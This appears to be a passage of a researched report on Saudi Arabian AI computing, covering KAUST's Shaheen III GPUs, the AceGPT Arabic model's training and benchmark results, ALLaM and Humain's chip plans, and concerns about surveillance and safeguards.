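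Shaheen III's GPUs cannot have trained a model like GPT-4 before 2026, because their partition was not yet open. It is unclear what became of the lab's project, but KAUST's other machines were far too small for it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about seven months on all of Shaheen III's GPUs and some 20 years on the 248 A100s in the Ibex cluster. When KAUST announced the finished machine in November 2025, it listed Arabic language models among the things the GPUs would make possible, but did not mention having already built a model like GPT-4.

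AceGPT, a much smaller model, appeared a month after the newspaper's report. The August sources may have been describing an exaggerated version of it, but the match is imperfect because Kerr and colleagues credited AceGPT to Jinchao Xu, a mathematician at KAUST, and did not mention the lab.

### AceGPT

AceGPT was largely a Shenzhen project. Of the paper's 20 authors, five worked at KAUST and the others at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and two research institutes in the city. Most of their grants came from Shenzhen or from China's national science foundation, and KAUST contributed through its baseline research fund.

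*AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) describes a model meant to answer as an Arabic speaker would expect. Developers often taught models in other languages to follow instructions by using examples translated from English, and the results could seem foreign. When the researchers put 20 Arabic questions to Jais, an Emirati model, only 3 of the 25 people in its answers had Arabic names, compared with 31 of 62 in AceGPT's answers.

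The researchers started with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, and first trained them on more text. The smaller version processed 30 billion tokens, of which 19.2 billion were Arabic and the rest English, to preserve its ability in English. The larger one processed only 10 billion, including 6 billion in Arabic, because the team was short of computing power. To save computing power, the team also kept Llama 2's original vocabulary, which contains the Arabic letters but encodes Arabic text inefficiently.

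Next they taught the model to follow instructions. They collected about 43,000 Arabic questions from Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic. They also added several public sets of examples, some of which they translated into Arabic before asking GPT-4 for new answers.

The last stage was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model is trained to produce answers that a second model scores highly. To train the scoring model, the researchers gave GPT-4 pairs of AceGPT's answers and asked which was better. GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first around 80 percent of the time, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and kept only the 12,000 pairs for which GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. They checked 800 examples against human judgements and found a correlation of 0.84.

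All this took little hardware. The team used 24 A100s to train on the extra text and eight for the instruction training. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, training both versions on the extra text would have taken about eight days in total. One KAUST user could now repeat that stage on Shaheen III in about a day, within the default limit of 64 GPUs.

The table compares the 13-billion-parameter AceGPT with Jais and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 had already surpassed. All scores are percentages.

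| Test | AceGPT | Jais | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on Arab culture | 75.0 | 61.4 (13 billion parameters) | 75.6 |
| The same, questions checked by Arabic speakers | 74.6 | 66.8 (13 billion) | 79.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, translated into Arabic) | 40.5 | 36.3 (30 billion) | 49.1 |
| School examinations (EXAMs) | 36.6 | 39.9 (30 billion) | 45.6 |

The paper's text gives AceGPT's general-knowledge score as 37.26 percent, but the subject scores in its table average 40.5 percent, so the lower number is probably left over from an earlier draft.

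GPT-4 also graded the models' written answers to 80 questions and rated AceGPT level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. That grade is weak evidence because GPT-4 had written many of the answers AceGPT was trained on and supplied many of the preferences used to train AceGPT's scoring model. Human comparisons on the same questions are better evidence. Three Arabic speakers preferred AceGPT's answers 16 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27 percent of the time, with ties in the rest. AceGPT won 65 percent of its comparisons with the larger Jais.

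*ArabicMMLU* (2024), a test by other researchers, also found AceGPT useful but limited. The 13-billion-parameter chat version answered about 52 percent of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 29 percent for random guessing. AceGPT was a respectable open Arabic model in 2023, but it was much weaker than GPT-4.

When Kerr and colleagues asked about AceGPT, KAUST called it "an individual research project by one of our professors" and said that it had not run on the Shaheen II supercomputer. The question was sensitive because staff feared that Chinese ties would endanger the US licence for Shaheen III. KAUST's answer is consistent with the AceGPT paper by Huang and colleagues, but its denial about the hardware is narrow, because Shaheen II had no GPUs and nobody would have chosen it for this job. Huang and colleagues do not say who owned the 24 A100s, which could have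 been in Thuwal or Shenzhen.

According to *AceGPT*, a project page from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, one of the Chinese partners, the collaboration led to applications for national-level projects in China and Saudi Arabia, and the model serves Chinese companies expanding into the Middle East. The institute planned versions with up to 70 billion parameters by the end of 2024, before KAUST owned any of Shaheen III's GPUs. It rated AceGPT's Arabic as close to GPT-4's, but the page gives no scores to support this. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, a follow-up paper co-written by Xu, addressed the vocabulary problem by adding Arabic word pieces gradually to avoid damaging what the model had already learned.

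### Work on the GPU partition

In its November 2025 announcement, KAUST listed "Arabic-centric Small and Large Language Models" first among the projects it promised, but gave no sizes or dates for them. It also promised a digital twin of the whole Arabian Peninsula, a simulation that joins atmosphere, sea and land and could help with extreme weather, oil spills and shipping. The list also included AI models to diagnose rare diseases in the Saudi population, better medical imaging, research on autism, and a robotic chemistry laboratory that would run day and night.

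*Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (Alhumaidi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is an early piece of research done on Shaheen III, which it acknowledges. Alhumaidi and two of the co-authors work at KAUST. They may have used either partition, though such neural networks usually run on GPUs.

The researchers wanted to store weather data in less space. A common compression method predicts each value and saves only the error, so better predictions should produce smaller files. They replaced the usual simple predictor with three existing AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, and tested them on about 1.7 terabytes of weather records. The AI predictions were more accurate, and for some variables the compression ratio was up to 9.6 times as high. But the conventional method compressed the dataset as a whole better, because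 its errors formed smoother patterns that are easier to compress.

This work is relevant to the digital twin, which would generate enormous files, but it is far from building one. The researchers also did not train a large model. They used existing models because a purpose-built one would need resources "beyond the reach of most academic environments". It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model on the GPUs, because one paper from June 2026 does not show what other groups were doing, and a team that started when the partition opened might not have published by then.

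The role of KAUST's AI Initiative is also unclear. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, has led it since 2021. Kerr and colleagues reported that the Initiative was "developing" Shaheen III, which is at best a loose description, because HPE built the machine and KAUST's Supercomputing Core Laboratory manages it. The Initiative may have pushed for a machine with many GPUs or expected to be one of its main users, and either would explain why the newspaper credited it.

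### ALLaM and Humain

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, rather than KAUST, developed the state's own language models, a family for Arabic and English called ALLaM. *ALLaM* (2024), the paper describing them, named AceGPT and Jais as the most prominent Arabic-focused models at the time. According to *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic language skills, ALLaM came in four sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained existing models further before fine-tuning them. AceGPT was developed the same way, with fewer resources.

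In 2024 the authority also announced a plan for a data centre with about 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, nearly twice as many as KAUST had ordered. It is unclear how many it installed. The following year Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain, which took over ALLaM and became the kingdom's main buyer of AI chips.

Humain has since announced a far larger model, humain-m3. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that it has 428 billion parameters and was trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text, about 50 times as many as the smaller AceGPT. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so takes less computation to train than its size suggests. It had the highest average score of the frontier models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Humain commissioned it with MiniMax, a Chinese developer, so it depended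 on Chinese expertise, as KAUST's much smaller model did. The report does not place the training in Saudi Arabia, and MiniMax may have done it elsewhere.

Humain's chip numbers are much larger than KAUST's, but most of them describe permission or intention.

| Buyer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KAUST | 2,800 GH200s | Installed, in use since early 2026 |
| Saudi Data and AI Authority | About 5,000 Nvidia GPUs | Planned in 2024 |
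| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | US export approval, November 2025 |
| Humain | AMD MI355Xs | In use by August 2026 |
| Humain | About 6,000 Nvidia B300s | Planned from late 2026 |
| Humain | About 21,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | Planned for mid-2027, agreements not final |

The GB300 uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which are about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. Counting one GPU per GB300, the November 2025 approval therefore covered roughly 30 times the AI computing power of Shaheen III, with 12.5 times as many chips. The approval limited how much American companies could ship, but Humain did not have to buy that much.

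The last two rows come from an October 2026 plan, first reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that those 50 come out of the 70-megawatt Vera Rubin phase, which leaves 20 megawatts for Humain's own cloud service. In proportion to power, that is about 6,000 of the phase's 21,000 GPUs. If none of the B300s go to the American customer, Humain would keep roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 GPUs.

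Humain did not say whether the plan adds to its earlier targets or is a step towards them. In May 2025 it had planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s, and that November it spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US over three years.

Humain has some hardware in service and has borrowed money for more. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers, but how many chips they contain is unclear. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans of November 2026, one of up to $293 million for GPUs that would draw about 25 megawatts and one of up to $373 million for power connections that could eventually support 1,000 megawatts. At the October plan's power per chip, 25 megawatts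 would run between 7,500 and 11,000 GPUs. Though a small part of Humain's plans, that is several times the size of KAUST's partition.

### Surveillance and safeguards

The Financial Times also reported a warning in 2023 that AI developed in Saudi Arabia and the UAE might lack the safeguards large technology companies were trying to build. Iverna McGowan, who directed the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said both governments often target journalists and human rights defenders. McGowan feared that AI could "turbocharge unlawful surveillance".

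AceGPT gave the critics some support on safeguards. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the model for bias or misinformation, and therefore limited it to academic research. The Shenzhen institute nevertheless later offered access to AceGPT for other companies' software, and it is unclear what safety tests came first.

To teach AceGPT its values, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, and told it that a good answer should follow Arabic "culture, customs, beliefs, and laws". This is a reasonable way to avoid answers that Arabic speakers would find alien or offensive. But some Arab governments punish peaceful criticism, and a model that learns to respect their laws might also learn to avoid criticising those governments. The culture test could not detect this, because it consisted of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as food, weddings, history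 and Islam.

Humain planned to release humain-m3's weights, the files others need to run or modify the model, only after safety training and fine-tuning. It had already opened the model to users as a research preview, so some apparently got access before that work was finished.

Evidence on surveillance is harder to find. KAUST's 2024 ban on intelligence work is not evidence of what users did, and it does not cover the GPUs. The size of the chip order is also a poor guide to the risk of surveillance. A security agency could sort through intercepted messages by running a freely available model on a few dozen GPUs, so it would have little need for a university's supercomputer.
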